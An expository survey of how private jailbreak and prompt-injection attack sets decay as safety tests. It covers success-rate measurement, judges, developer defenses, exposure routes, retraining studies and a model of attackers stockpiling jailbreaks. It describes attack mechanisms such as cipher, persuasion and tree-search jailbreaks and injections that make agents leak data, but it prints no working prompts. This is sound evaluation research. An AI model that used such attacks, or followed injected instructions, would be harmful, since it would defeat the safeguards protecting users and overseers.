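# How private sets of jailbreak attacks lose their value as tests

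## Why an attack set stops measuring a model's safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as writing instructions it refuses to write when asked plainly. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and many add a guard classifier, a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it judges harmful. Prompt injection is a related attack on AI agents, which read email, open web pages and operate software for a user. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and a successful injection makes the agent carry them out, for instance by sending private data to a stranger. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks, which get around safety mechanisms, from injections, which exploit the agent's inability to tell the user's instructions from untrusted data.

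Evaluators test safeguards by running an attack set, a stored collection of attacks, against models. Many sets are public. Others, such as the prompts behind Scale AI's adversarial robustness leaderboard, stay private because a developer that has the attacks can prepare a model for them. Secrecy helps only for a time, since developers obtain attacks in several ways. The score on the set can then drop close to zero while the model remains vulnerable to attacks outside it. The survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) gives three reasons why fixed safety tests lose value: developers block attacks that used to work, test data leaks into training data, and attackers invent methods that the test does not contain.

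### What an attack success rate depends on

Such a test usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output or action under a stated judge and number of tries. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another AI model with scoring instructions. When the evaluator allows several tries, they normally count each harmful request once, as a success if any try succeeds.

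The number of tries alone can produce large differences. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, one with a success rate of 89% and the other with 31%. The researchers behind that comparison had collected 392 responses per request for the method with 89% and a single response for the method with 31%. If each response is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of K responses is harmful with probability

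1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 tries is 0.98, so a request that fails 99 times in 100 looks almost certain to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests.

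The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attack methods on three small open models with 50 requests. One method translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers merely translated the request back into English. In the same study, changing the number and arrangement of tries turned one method's 32-point lead over another into a 50-point deficit. The researchers did not repeat the whole experiment or check their model judge against independent labels, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but noise is unlikely to explain swings this large.

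Some judges are more accurate than others. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. A judge that matched refusal phrases agreed with the experts in 56.0% of cases, while the best model judge agreed in 90.7%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that judges also use different definitions of success, so apparent progress from one study to the next can depend on which judge the researchers used.

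Using one judge throughout does not remove the problem, because a judge may err differently on different models. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally unsafe models (α = 0.5) and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On one model, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, which gives a measured rate of 0.60. On the other, it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, which gives 0.46. A comparison between an old model and its successor can be misleading in the same way, because the successor may word its refusals differently.

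Attack methods also have settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that a method's best single setting fell 18 to 33 points short of all the tested settings combined. A success rate is therefore close to uninterpretable unless it is reported with the judge, the number of tries and the settings, and a change in any of these can look like a change in the model.

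### How a developer turns an attack into a defense

A developer that obtains a working attack can reproduce it and generate variants that use the same trick with different wording, topics or languages. It then has three options, which differ in how broadly they apply beyond these attacks.

Refusal training changes the model. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the procedure as applied to prompt injection. The researchers created varied conversations in which an agent uses tools such as email and calendars, then inserted many thousands of successful injections produced by automated attackers. For each injection, they gave the model an extra warning to get a correct response, and used a classifier to discard any response that still followed the injected instruction. Fine-tuning on the pairs of attack and correct response trained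 the model to ignore the injection and continue with the user's task. The team used this procedure, along with reinforcement learning, in developing Gemini 2.5.

A guard classifier screens a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. The developer trains the classifier on variants of the attack, labelled harmful, and on ordinary prompts, labelled harmless. The model would still comply if the attack got through.

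The easiest option is a filter rule that blocks a phrase, a format or a template. The rule stops the attack and close copies, but a reworded version may get past it. Chao and colleagues tested the most popular jailbreak template from a public website. It worked for 90% of requests on Vicuna, an open model, and for none on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so well known, though outsiders cannot see how. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, predicts that developers may increasingly set their systems to refuse prompts with known jailbreak characteristics.

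Any of these defenses can bring the score on a known attack set to nearly zero. They differ greatly in how well they stop other attacks, and a reader can't tell from the score which of them the developer used.

### How attacks reach developers

Exposure is any event through which a developer obtains an attack. There are four main routes.

1. Disclosure for patching. Evaluators report attacks so that the developer can fix the weakness. Chao and colleagues shared theirs with leading AI companies before publication, and they expected the collection to help developers train safer models.
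2. Logs. A test of a closed model normally runs on the developer's own servers, so every prompt and every answer passes through the developer's systems. A contract may forbid the developer to keep them or train on them, but the evaluator can rarely check.
3. Shared vendors and red teamers. People who attack models for a living may work for an evaluator one month and for a developer the next. Even if they hand over no files, they bring their techniques with them.
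4. Leaks and publication. Once a set is online, it can end up in the text on which developers train models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, count this among the ways in which a safety benchmark stops working as a held-out set, meaning a set that the developer could not have trained on.

The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others. Disclosure and publication happen in public. With logs and shared staff, an outsider can usually establish that a developer could have trained on the attacks, but seldom that it did.

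A score can also fall without the attacks being exposed. A developer's own red team may find the same attack independently, and the developer may patch it. The set then loses its value just as it would after a leak.

If a model has instead become better at recognising harmful requests in any form, a lower score is correct. Greater capability does not automatically bring this improvement. The Google DeepMind researchers had attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and saw capabilities rise dramatically without a similar gain in resistance to injections. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

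Secrecy may also fail if the format of a test is predictable. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) warn about developers fine-tuning models on the formats of benchmarks that set security tasks for AI agents. They also hypothesize that training a model on knowledge of how benchmarks work could raise its scores even if it has never been trained on any of the items. If that carries over to jailbreaks, an evaluator who keeps every prompt secret but always uses the same style of prompt still reveals information that could raise a model's score.

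### Decay as a difference between two rates

Decay is the loss of an attack set's power to predict how a model fares against new attacks. To measure it, an evaluator needs fresh attacks, which the developer of the tested model has not seen. Then

decay = success rate of fresh attacks − success rate of the kept set,

with both rates taken on the same model and with equal effort. Equal effort means the same judge, the same number of tries, the same access to the model, and comparable time and skill in making the attacks.

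In an invented example of the calculation, an evaluator tests an old model and its successor with both a kept set of attacks and fresh ones.

| | Old model | New model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept set | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| Fresh attacks | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

Ten points of the 38-point fall on the kept set are real robustness, because they appear against fresh attacks too. The other 28 points (30 − 2) are specific to the set. An evaluator with only the kept set would report that the new model stops 95% of the attacks that used to succeed, while the reduction against fresh attacks is a quarter.

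The example assumes that both kinds of attack succeeded equally often against the old model. If the fresh attacks had already scored 15 points higher than the kept set on that model, then 15 of the 28 points would reflect stronger attacks and only 13 would be decay. Small sets also add noise. With 100 independent attacks on each side, a difference between 10% and 15% is about one standard error, too small to support a conclusion, while a difference between 2% and 30% is far larger than chance would explain.

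Google DeepMind researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 stored prompts containing injections they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They then ran automated attacks directly against Gemini 2.5. The strongest reached a success rate of 53.6% in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario, compared with 99.8% and 100% on Gemini 2.0. The researchers write that without the new attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

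The two fresh rates are about 36 and 77 points above the 18%, but these gaps are not clean measures of decay. The fresh rates are for the best injection that an attacker found, while the 18% is an average over a large set with five tools and three kinds of private data. The stored injections were also made for Gemini 2.0, and an attack made for one model may fail to transfer to another. Some of the drop may therefore have happened without any training on attacks. The result also depends on the type of fresh attack. On Gemini 2.5, a method that searches through random tokens succeeded only 4.2% of the time with email and never with the calendar. Both rates are below the stored set's, so an evaluator who used only that method would have found no decay.

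The condition of equal effort is easy to miss when comparing old and new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from published collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The paper takes the gap as a sign of overfitting and perhaps of training on the test data. It also describes the published prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as requests whose context the guard had to understand. The new prompts may well have been harder for any guard, even one that had never seen the published prompts, so the 57-point gap does not show how much of the drop came from overfitting and how much from harder prompts.

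Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that most benchmarks decay slowly, but security benchmarks decay as fast as people disclose and patch vulnerabilities. They note that researchers used intrusion detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years. The benchmarks they discuss test an agent as the attacker, so familiarity with the test makes the agent look more capable. In jailbreak tests, familiarity with the attacks makes the model look safer instead. They propose keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and running a live set of recent tasks beside it. For jailbreaks, this would provide the two results to subtract, one from the stable set and one from the live set.

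Li and colleagues, who interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and reviewed earlier research, note that the field has no established norms for when to retire or revise a benchmark. Benchmarks have nothing comparable to the version numbers and deprecation notices that software libraries use.

### Low scores without decay

A set of attacks chosen because they succeeded will usually score lower on a rerun, even if nobody has patched the model. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so some attacks enter the set after succeeding by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts, of which 100 succeed 80% of the time and 900 succeed 5% of the time. On average, 80 of the strong prompts and 45 of the weak ones succeed on the first try and go into the set. When the evaluator reruns these 125 on the unchanged model, about 66 succeed, so the score falls from 100% to 53%.

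The effect can be larger in practice. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), a study of attacks that try many random variations of a request, took prompts that had succeeded once and ran each 100 more times. On average, they succeeded again only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. An evaluator who compared the attacks' success rate on a later model with the original 100% would see a large improvement even if the safeguards had not changed. The remedy is to rerun the finished set several times on the old model and use the resulting success rate as the baseline.

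A low score may also mean that the attacks were too weak from the start. If a set succeeded 3% of the time on the old model and succeeds 2% of the time on the new one, the 2% is no evidence that the new model is robust or that the set was exposed. In Chao and colleagues' test, the popular template failed on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they attributed to a patch, but it also failed on every request to Llama 2. The score is zero whether the developer blocked the attack or the attack never worked on the model. Only an earlier score on a comparable model can distinguish the two, so an evaluator should record a set's success rate before any developer can see the set.

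### Holding out single attacks or whole families

An attack family consists of attacks that work by the same mechanism, however differently they are worded. A held-out attack can therefore closely resemble attacks the developer has already seen. For example, an evaluator could take 1,000 attacks from five families, give 800 to a developer and keep 200 drawn at random. If the families are equally large, the developer has seen about 160 attacks from the same family as each of the 200. A good score on the 200 shows that the defense works against new wording, but it is no evidence about a sixth family.

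Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 18 datasets. The AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.996 when single prompts were held out at random but 0.912 when an entire dataset was held out at a time. In the six datasets with official test portions, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points lower when the classifier had seen nothing from that dataset. This is probably because datasets have recognisable styles, so a detector can do well by learning formatting instead of what makes a prompt an attack. A separate classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Datasets don't correspond exactly to attack families, since one dataset may mix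 several mechanisms and two datasets may share one, so the gap between families could be larger or smaller than the one Fomin found.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar result for a single guard model. Attacks from a genetic search, which evolves prompts by mutation and selection, got past an 8-billion-parameter guard in 3% of attempts, while attacks written by a language model got past it in 19%. An evaluator who had only the genetic attacks would have concluded that the guard stopped nearly everything. The genetic search did worse despite its larger budget, a median of 720 candidate prompts per request compared with 24 for the language model. Of the attempts that succeeded, 55 did so only for the language model, 6 only for the genetic search and 3 for both.

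In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) hold out entire attack methods to test whether a monitor can at least notice that a stream of attacks comes from a method it doesn't know. They define a source as one attack method applied to one model. Their two monitors were designed to notice new sources but detected only 65% and 46% of them.

Developers face the same limit when they test their own defenses. The Google DeepMind researchers used different tools, conversations and private data in their training and test sets, but generated the injections in both with the same attack algorithms. They conclude that the training protects against known attacks, and that any protection against unknown ones is "unquantifiable".

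A developer needs only one prompt from a family of attacks to start generating variants, so a single leaked prompt can spoil every other prompt of its kind in a private attack set, including those the evaluator never disclosed. Exposure therefore does more damage to the set than a count of leaked prompts would suggest.

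## How fast defenses learn attacks they have been shown

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a developer gains from one leaked prompt. They start from the view that no defense has yet stopped every attack, and ask how well a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of examples.

### One example of each attack

The experiment used six jailbreak strategies. One has a second model rewrite the prompt until it works, another spreads the request over several conversation turns, and a third hides it in a cipher. The researchers ran every strategy on three separate groups of 100 harmful requests. They used the first group as examples for the defense to learn from, the second to test it on the same versions of the strategies, and the third to test it on versions it had not seen, such as a different cipher. The targets were GPT-4o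 and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that screens inputs.

The strongest of the five defenses they tried works in four steps.

1. The developer observes one successful attack from each strategy.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind the example and writes a new attack in the same style for a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 such attempts per strategy.
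3. The developer fine-tunes the guard classifier on these attacks and on harmless prompts from real users.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses as often as it did before.

Averaged over the three targets, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the versions the defense had seen and by 93.6% on the unseen versions. If the same reductions applied to a private attack set that succeeded 48% of the time, its success rate would drop to about 0.2% after the developer had seen one prompt from each family. The success rate of a second set with altered versions of the same attacks would drop to about 3%.

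Most of this effect depends on the generated variants. When the researchers trained the classifier only on the observed examples, repeated to fill a training set of the same size, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both test groups. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger.

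Peng and colleagues also had a language model write filter rules from the same material. With one example per strategy, the rules cut the attacks' success more than 15-fold on versions already seen, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen versions than the fine-tuned classifier did.

Every "unseen" attack in this experiment is a new version of a strategy the defense had already been shown, so the 15-fold reduction is no evidence of how the defense would handle a seventh strategy. The researchers also chose the new versions themselves, and they warn that attackers who know how the defense works may design attacks around it. The experiment measures the defense's learning speed in examples rather than days. It assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards from the model's output, and how long that takes will vary between developers.

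### Public jailbreaks over nine months

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, studied jailbreak detection over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted templates and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many votes or votes that were rising quickly, and inserted a different harmful request into each. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums. The detector was a small language model fine-tuned to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

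The researchers first trained the detector on one month of labelled data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. They then retrained it every week without further human labels. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added these to the training data for the next detector, treating the labels as correct. This version missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as a detector retrained weekly on true labels.

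Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Any new jailbreak it missed went into the training data as harmless, but nearly all of a given week's jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the current detector to label them correctly. Training on them prepared the next detector for slightly different ones. The frozen detector was not retrained, so the small changes accumulated over nine months.

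The way the researchers built the dataset probably helped the detector. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website came from only 76 templates, so the average template appears about 40 times with different requests, which gives a detector many chances to learn it.

Self-labelling was less reliable when the detector started with less data or was retrained less often. With only one week of labelled data to start and a looser false-alarm limit of 0.3%, the detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 4.4% when retrained monthly. When retrained every two months, it missed 4.5%, the same as a detector that was never retrained.

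The weekly retrained detector missed most jailbreaks when the attacks changed abruptly. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts generated with two automated attack methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that do not appear in their dataset. Of the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other. A second monitor caught 51% and 79%. This monitor looks for prompts that have drawn a harmful answer, separates the jailbreak from the request, and tries the jailbreak on ten other harmful requests. Because it tests a jailbreak's effect, unfamiliar wording matters less. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on the main dataset, so Piet and colleagues propose using both.

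They also assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. The people who posted jailbreaks in 2023 wanted to get past the chatbots of the time, and they could not test their prompts against a detector that did not yet exist. The 0.3% therefore applies to attacks that change for reasons other than evading the detector, and should not be expected to hold for adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks against the particular defense they face.

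The frozen detector is perhaps the more worrying result for the owner of a private attack set. It was trained on one month of public jailbreaks and still caught 94.5% of those in circulation at the end of the year. A private set written in the style of popular jailbreaks may therefore contain little that a developer has not already learned from public ones, even if none of its prompts leak.

### A guard classifier retrained in production

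Both of these studies simulate a defender, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real one, a guard classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies sells to businesses. Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated it mainly through an automated procedure. Company staff first confirm that a new kind of harmful prompt is getting through, describe it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples. The system discards faulty samples and keeps mainly those that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about. It then trains a new classifier on these and the samples kept from all earlier rounds.

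A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a second stage of training, and about two of those hours are human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In two months the procedure handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which went to the staff after two failed attempts. The 16 hours start when staff confirm a threat, so they don't include any time the attack went unnoticed.

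Ming and colleagues track six of these threats across six successive versions of the classifier, each trained on one more threat than the last. Three of the threats are jailbreak techniques, and three are harmful topics that the classifier did not yet cover. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

| Threat, in order of training | Original classifier | Just before its own round | Just after | After all six rounds |
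|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

For each threat, most of the gain came in the round devoted to it. The score for mathematical symbols rose by 11 points over five rounds aimed at other threats, then by 28 points in the round aimed at them. Training on one technique evidently gave some protection against others, but far less than training on those techniques directly.

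The researchers reproduced one published attack from outside Sangfor's data for each of the three jailbreak techniques, and the final classifier scored between 92 and 97 on them without having trained on any. The classifier also kept what it had learned, as the last column shows, because each round trains on the samples from all earlier rounds. If a developer trains this way, leaving an attack set unused for a few months is unlikely to restore its value.

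The F1 scores can rise without any change in how many attacks get through. On role-play, the original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After training, it caught 97.7% of harmful prompts and blocked 1.7% of harmless ones. F1 rose by 14 points, but an attack success rate would hardly have changed. Training did close a real gap on requests for help with gambling, where detection rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, but those prompts were new in topic rather than in attack technique. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor and are assessing their own product, though they have published the test sets.

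### Published attacks on newer models

If developers learn attacks this readily, published attacks should work less well on later models. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same model family. The researchers take this as a sign that safety training has improved.

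Better safety training could explain the result, but so could patching. All the methods come from published research, so developers of later models could have trained on examples or built filters against them. The study did not test fresh attacks on the same 12 models, so it lacks one of the two success rates needed to calculate decay and cannot separate the two explanations.

Huang and colleagues observe that jailbreaks sometimes succeed less often against smaller models because these models cannot follow complicated, multi-step prompts and give incoherent or irrelevant answers. The models then count as resistant even though they haven't refused anything. A comparison by release date mixes this effect with the effects of training and patching unless the models are similar in size and ability.

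The judge also affects the measured success rates. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer completely satisfies the original harmful request. Some methods did much worse than their inventors had reported because of this stricter standard, not because the models were newer. The researchers used the same judge for all 12 models, which makes the results easier to compare. However, they measured its accuracy, 95.2%, on 330 answers from only one model, GPT-4o mini, and it may make different errors on answers from other models.

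### A newer model that did worse

The trend also has exceptions. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and found the newest to be the least robust. Franco used two kinds of attack on all three. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones using the target's answers. In persuasion, the attacker model reframes the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without any feedback. Researchers had described tree search by 2023 and persuasion by 2024, so Anthropic had ample time to prepare for both. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, found the answer harmful.

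| Model | Tree search | Persuasion | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

With 15,652 attempts on each model, chance cannot explain these differences. A change in the attacks might explain some of them, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer attacker model, which may have written better prompts. But Franco points out that a stronger attacker should not make the target look safer on any type of request, yet tree search succeeded on only 5.5% of child-safety attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 10.2% against Fable 5.

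Another argument is weaker because it rests on the claim that the tree-search gap between the two Fable models disappears entirely among prompts that drew an answer, when the study's figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. Franco concludes that only the direction of the change is defensible, not its exact size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter.

The rates also depend on how often a model answers, because an empty response cannot be harmful. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the prompts and Fable 5.1 to 24%. Among answered prompts, the tree-search rates are fairly close, as the figures above show, so much of Fable 5's advantage there came from not replying. An empty response is still a successful defense from the developer's point of view. The persuasion rates among answered prompts remain far apart, at 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1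 was much more vulnerable to persuasion when it did answer.

The result does not depend on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. The combined success rates are 4.5% for Fable 5 and 9.9% for Fable 5.1 if one judge out of five is enough, and 0.8% and 4.1% if all five must agree. Opus 4.8's ranking is less stable, since it does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 under the most lenient rules.

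Franco also tried six fixed disguises, such as encodings and well-known role-play templates, on the two older models. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 0.17% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Such disguises are the easiest kind of attack to store in a set and reuse. An evaluator who relied on them would have reported that both models were nearly invulnerable, although tree search could break one model on 8.5% of requests and the other on 5.0%.

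### Old sets as regression tests

Software developers rerun regression tests after each change to check that what used to work still works. Old attack sets work well for this, even if every prompt in them is public. A low score on an exposed set proves little, but a score that rises from one model to the next shows that the developer has lost protection it once had against attacks it had every opportunity to learn. Fable 5.1's result on persuasion would be a regression of this kind if a rerun with the same attacker gave the same result.

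Sangfor builds such a check into its updates. It deploys a new classifier only if the classifier's F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise, the system trains the classifier further or generates new data.

An outside evaluator also needs fixed test conditions and a baseline from repeated runs on the old model. Suppose 500 stored prompts succeed 1% of the time on the old model, or about 5 successes per run. If 15 succeed on the new model, chance is a poor explanation, because independent prompts with the old success rate would produce 15 or more successes in fewer than one in 4,000 runs. But prompts from one family tend to succeed or fail together, so the evaluator should check which families the extra successes come from.

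Results by family and topic are also worth reporting because they show improvements that a single combined rate would hide. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, resistance to persuasion fell sharply, while resistance to tree search on child-safety requests improved.

The main weakness of Franco's comparison is that the attacker can change between rounds. Stored prompts avoid this problem, but a filter rule can keep their success rate at zero while the same trick works again when reworded. A more sensitive regression test would therefore include new prompts from the old families, written each time by the same attacker model with the same settings. This test would be harder for a defense to pass by memorising text, though it would still not cover unknown attacks.

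### Attacks that nobody shares

Defenders had seen or could have read about all the attacks discussed so far. It is harder to study how long an attack lasts if its owner tells nobody, because secret attacks leave few records. The best data come from software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, and the flaw is a zero-day as long as nobody has publicly released a fix.

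RAND obtained rare access to information on 207 exploits for software flaws that a private research group had held between 2002 and 2016. More than half were still unknown to the public, and an average based only on the others would have been too short. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, which counts a still-unknown exploit as having lasted at least until the end of the study. They estimated that exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from the group's discovery of the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted whether its exploit would last long, though they may have had too little data to detect one.

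They also estimated how often someone else found and disclosed the same flaw. In a typical year this happened to 5.7% of the group's stock. Ablon's slides on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* for the Black Hat security conference give 0.87% for 90 days and 40% for the whole 14 years. The yearly figure is lower than the 13% or so of exploits that would end each year if the risk were constant and the average lifetime were 6.9 years. This is probably partly because the 5.7% is a median over yearly intervals, during which the group kept adding new exploits that had little time to be found.

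These estimates have limits even for software. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on whether governments should disclose the flaws they find, describes the dataset as small and possibly unusual. It also points out that RAND counted public disclosures, which would miss flaws that a rival intelligence agency found and kept secret. Exploits can also stop working without being discovered. The Intercept (2017) reported that software upgrades made some of the short-lived ones useless.

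With those reservations, the study suggests that an attack can stay effective for years if it is kept secret. For several reasons, this is much less likely for jailbreaks of hosted AI models, which users access through the developer's servers.

The most important difference is that using an attack on a hosted model reveals it to the provider, perhaps as early as the first test. A software exploit runs on the target's computer, and the software's maker usually receives no copy. RAND's figures are for exploits that mostly stayed hidden from the vendor, and an evaluator can keep an attack hidden from a hosted model's provider only by never running it.

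Repairs to a hosted model also reach users sooner than software patches, which customers have to install themselves. The developer can replace a guard classifier for all users at once, and Sangfor's experience suggests that preparing the replacement may take less than a day.

A third difference is that a private jailbreak can stop working even if nobody else has found it, because the developer has trained a guard on another attack from the same family. A patch ruins a private software exploit only after a second group finds the same flaw or one very close to it. For jailbreaks, the relevant rediscovery rate would be how often someone finds another attack from the same family, which is presumably higher than the rate for single prompts.

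The targets also change at different speeds. Old code can remain in use for many years, while AI developers replace their models within months. A new model may respond differently to a jailbreak for reasons unrelated to any patch. It may even be more vulnerable, as the persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 seem to show.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closer to the RAND case. Tests on a private computer send nothing to the developer, and the developer cannot change copies already downloaded. An attack tested only on such models might stay secret for a long time. For jailbreaks of hosted models, though, 6.9 years is probably far too long an estimate. An evaluator could still use RAND's method by recording when each private attack first worked, when it stopped working, and which attacks still work.

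### Why some attackers may wait

If using a jailbreak helps the developer block it, an attacker has a reason to save it. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers may be keeping their strongest jailbreaks for more capable models, which could do more harmful work for them. If so, the attacks that evaluators and developers observe today make safeguards look stronger than they are.

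The essay supports this with a small model. Suppose that the chance of a saved jailbreak still working halves every h months. Suppose also that the capabilities of AI models double every τ months, and that each doubling adds as much value to the jailbreak as it has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor shrinks with time and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait,

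Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ,

or no waiting at all if this is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Waiting then pays whenever the half-life h is longer than about 3 months. For a jailbreak with a half-life of a year, the best wait is about 13 months, and the expected value is 1.9 times that of immediate use.

The essay argues from incentives and offers no data on what attackers actually do. The half-life of an unused jailbreak is unknown, and the retraining studies don't measure it, because they test what happens after a defender has seen an attack. The value of misuse may level off or grow faster than the model assumes. Attackers who need money now, or who expect a competitor to use the same trick first, have less reason to wait. The essay concedes that some new models remain vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. An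 attacker would have little need to save better ones for those models.

The argument seems most plausible for a few well-funded groups that already stockpile software exploits. Even a few such groups would matter for tests, because an evaluator's fresh attacks would be weaker than the best attacks in existence, and the success rate of those fresh attacks would be a lower bound on what such a group could achieve. Fast retraining offers no protection before an attack is first used, since Peng and colleagues' method needs at least one observed example and Sangfor's procedure needs 30. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that reacting quickly works best when each failure does little damage, and may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause substantial harm.

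## Scale AI's private adversarial robustness leaderboard

Scale AI sells training data and testing services to AI developers. In May 2024, its research lab SEAL (Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab) began publishing leaderboards based on private prompts. Scale AI claimed in the launch post, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), that nobody could game these datasets. It cited a rule that guards against exposure through server logs by letting a developer's models enter a leaderboard only the first time the developer encounters the prompts. The first leaderboards covered coding, mathematics and similar skills. Scale AI added one for jailbreaks, *Adversarial Robustness*, later that year.

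### How Scale wrote and graded the prompts

Ten full-time red teamers wrote the attack set of 1,000 single-message prompts. They wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting a specific model. A colleague who had written no prompts and seen no model responses then made the final selection, removing duplicates and clearly low-quality prompts.

Nobody selected the prompts for having worked before, so selection should not make the success rate drop on a rerun. The procedure should also have kept most of the set out of developers' logs until the test. But authors who write prompts without testing them on a target model get no feedback on whether they work, and most of these prompts failed.

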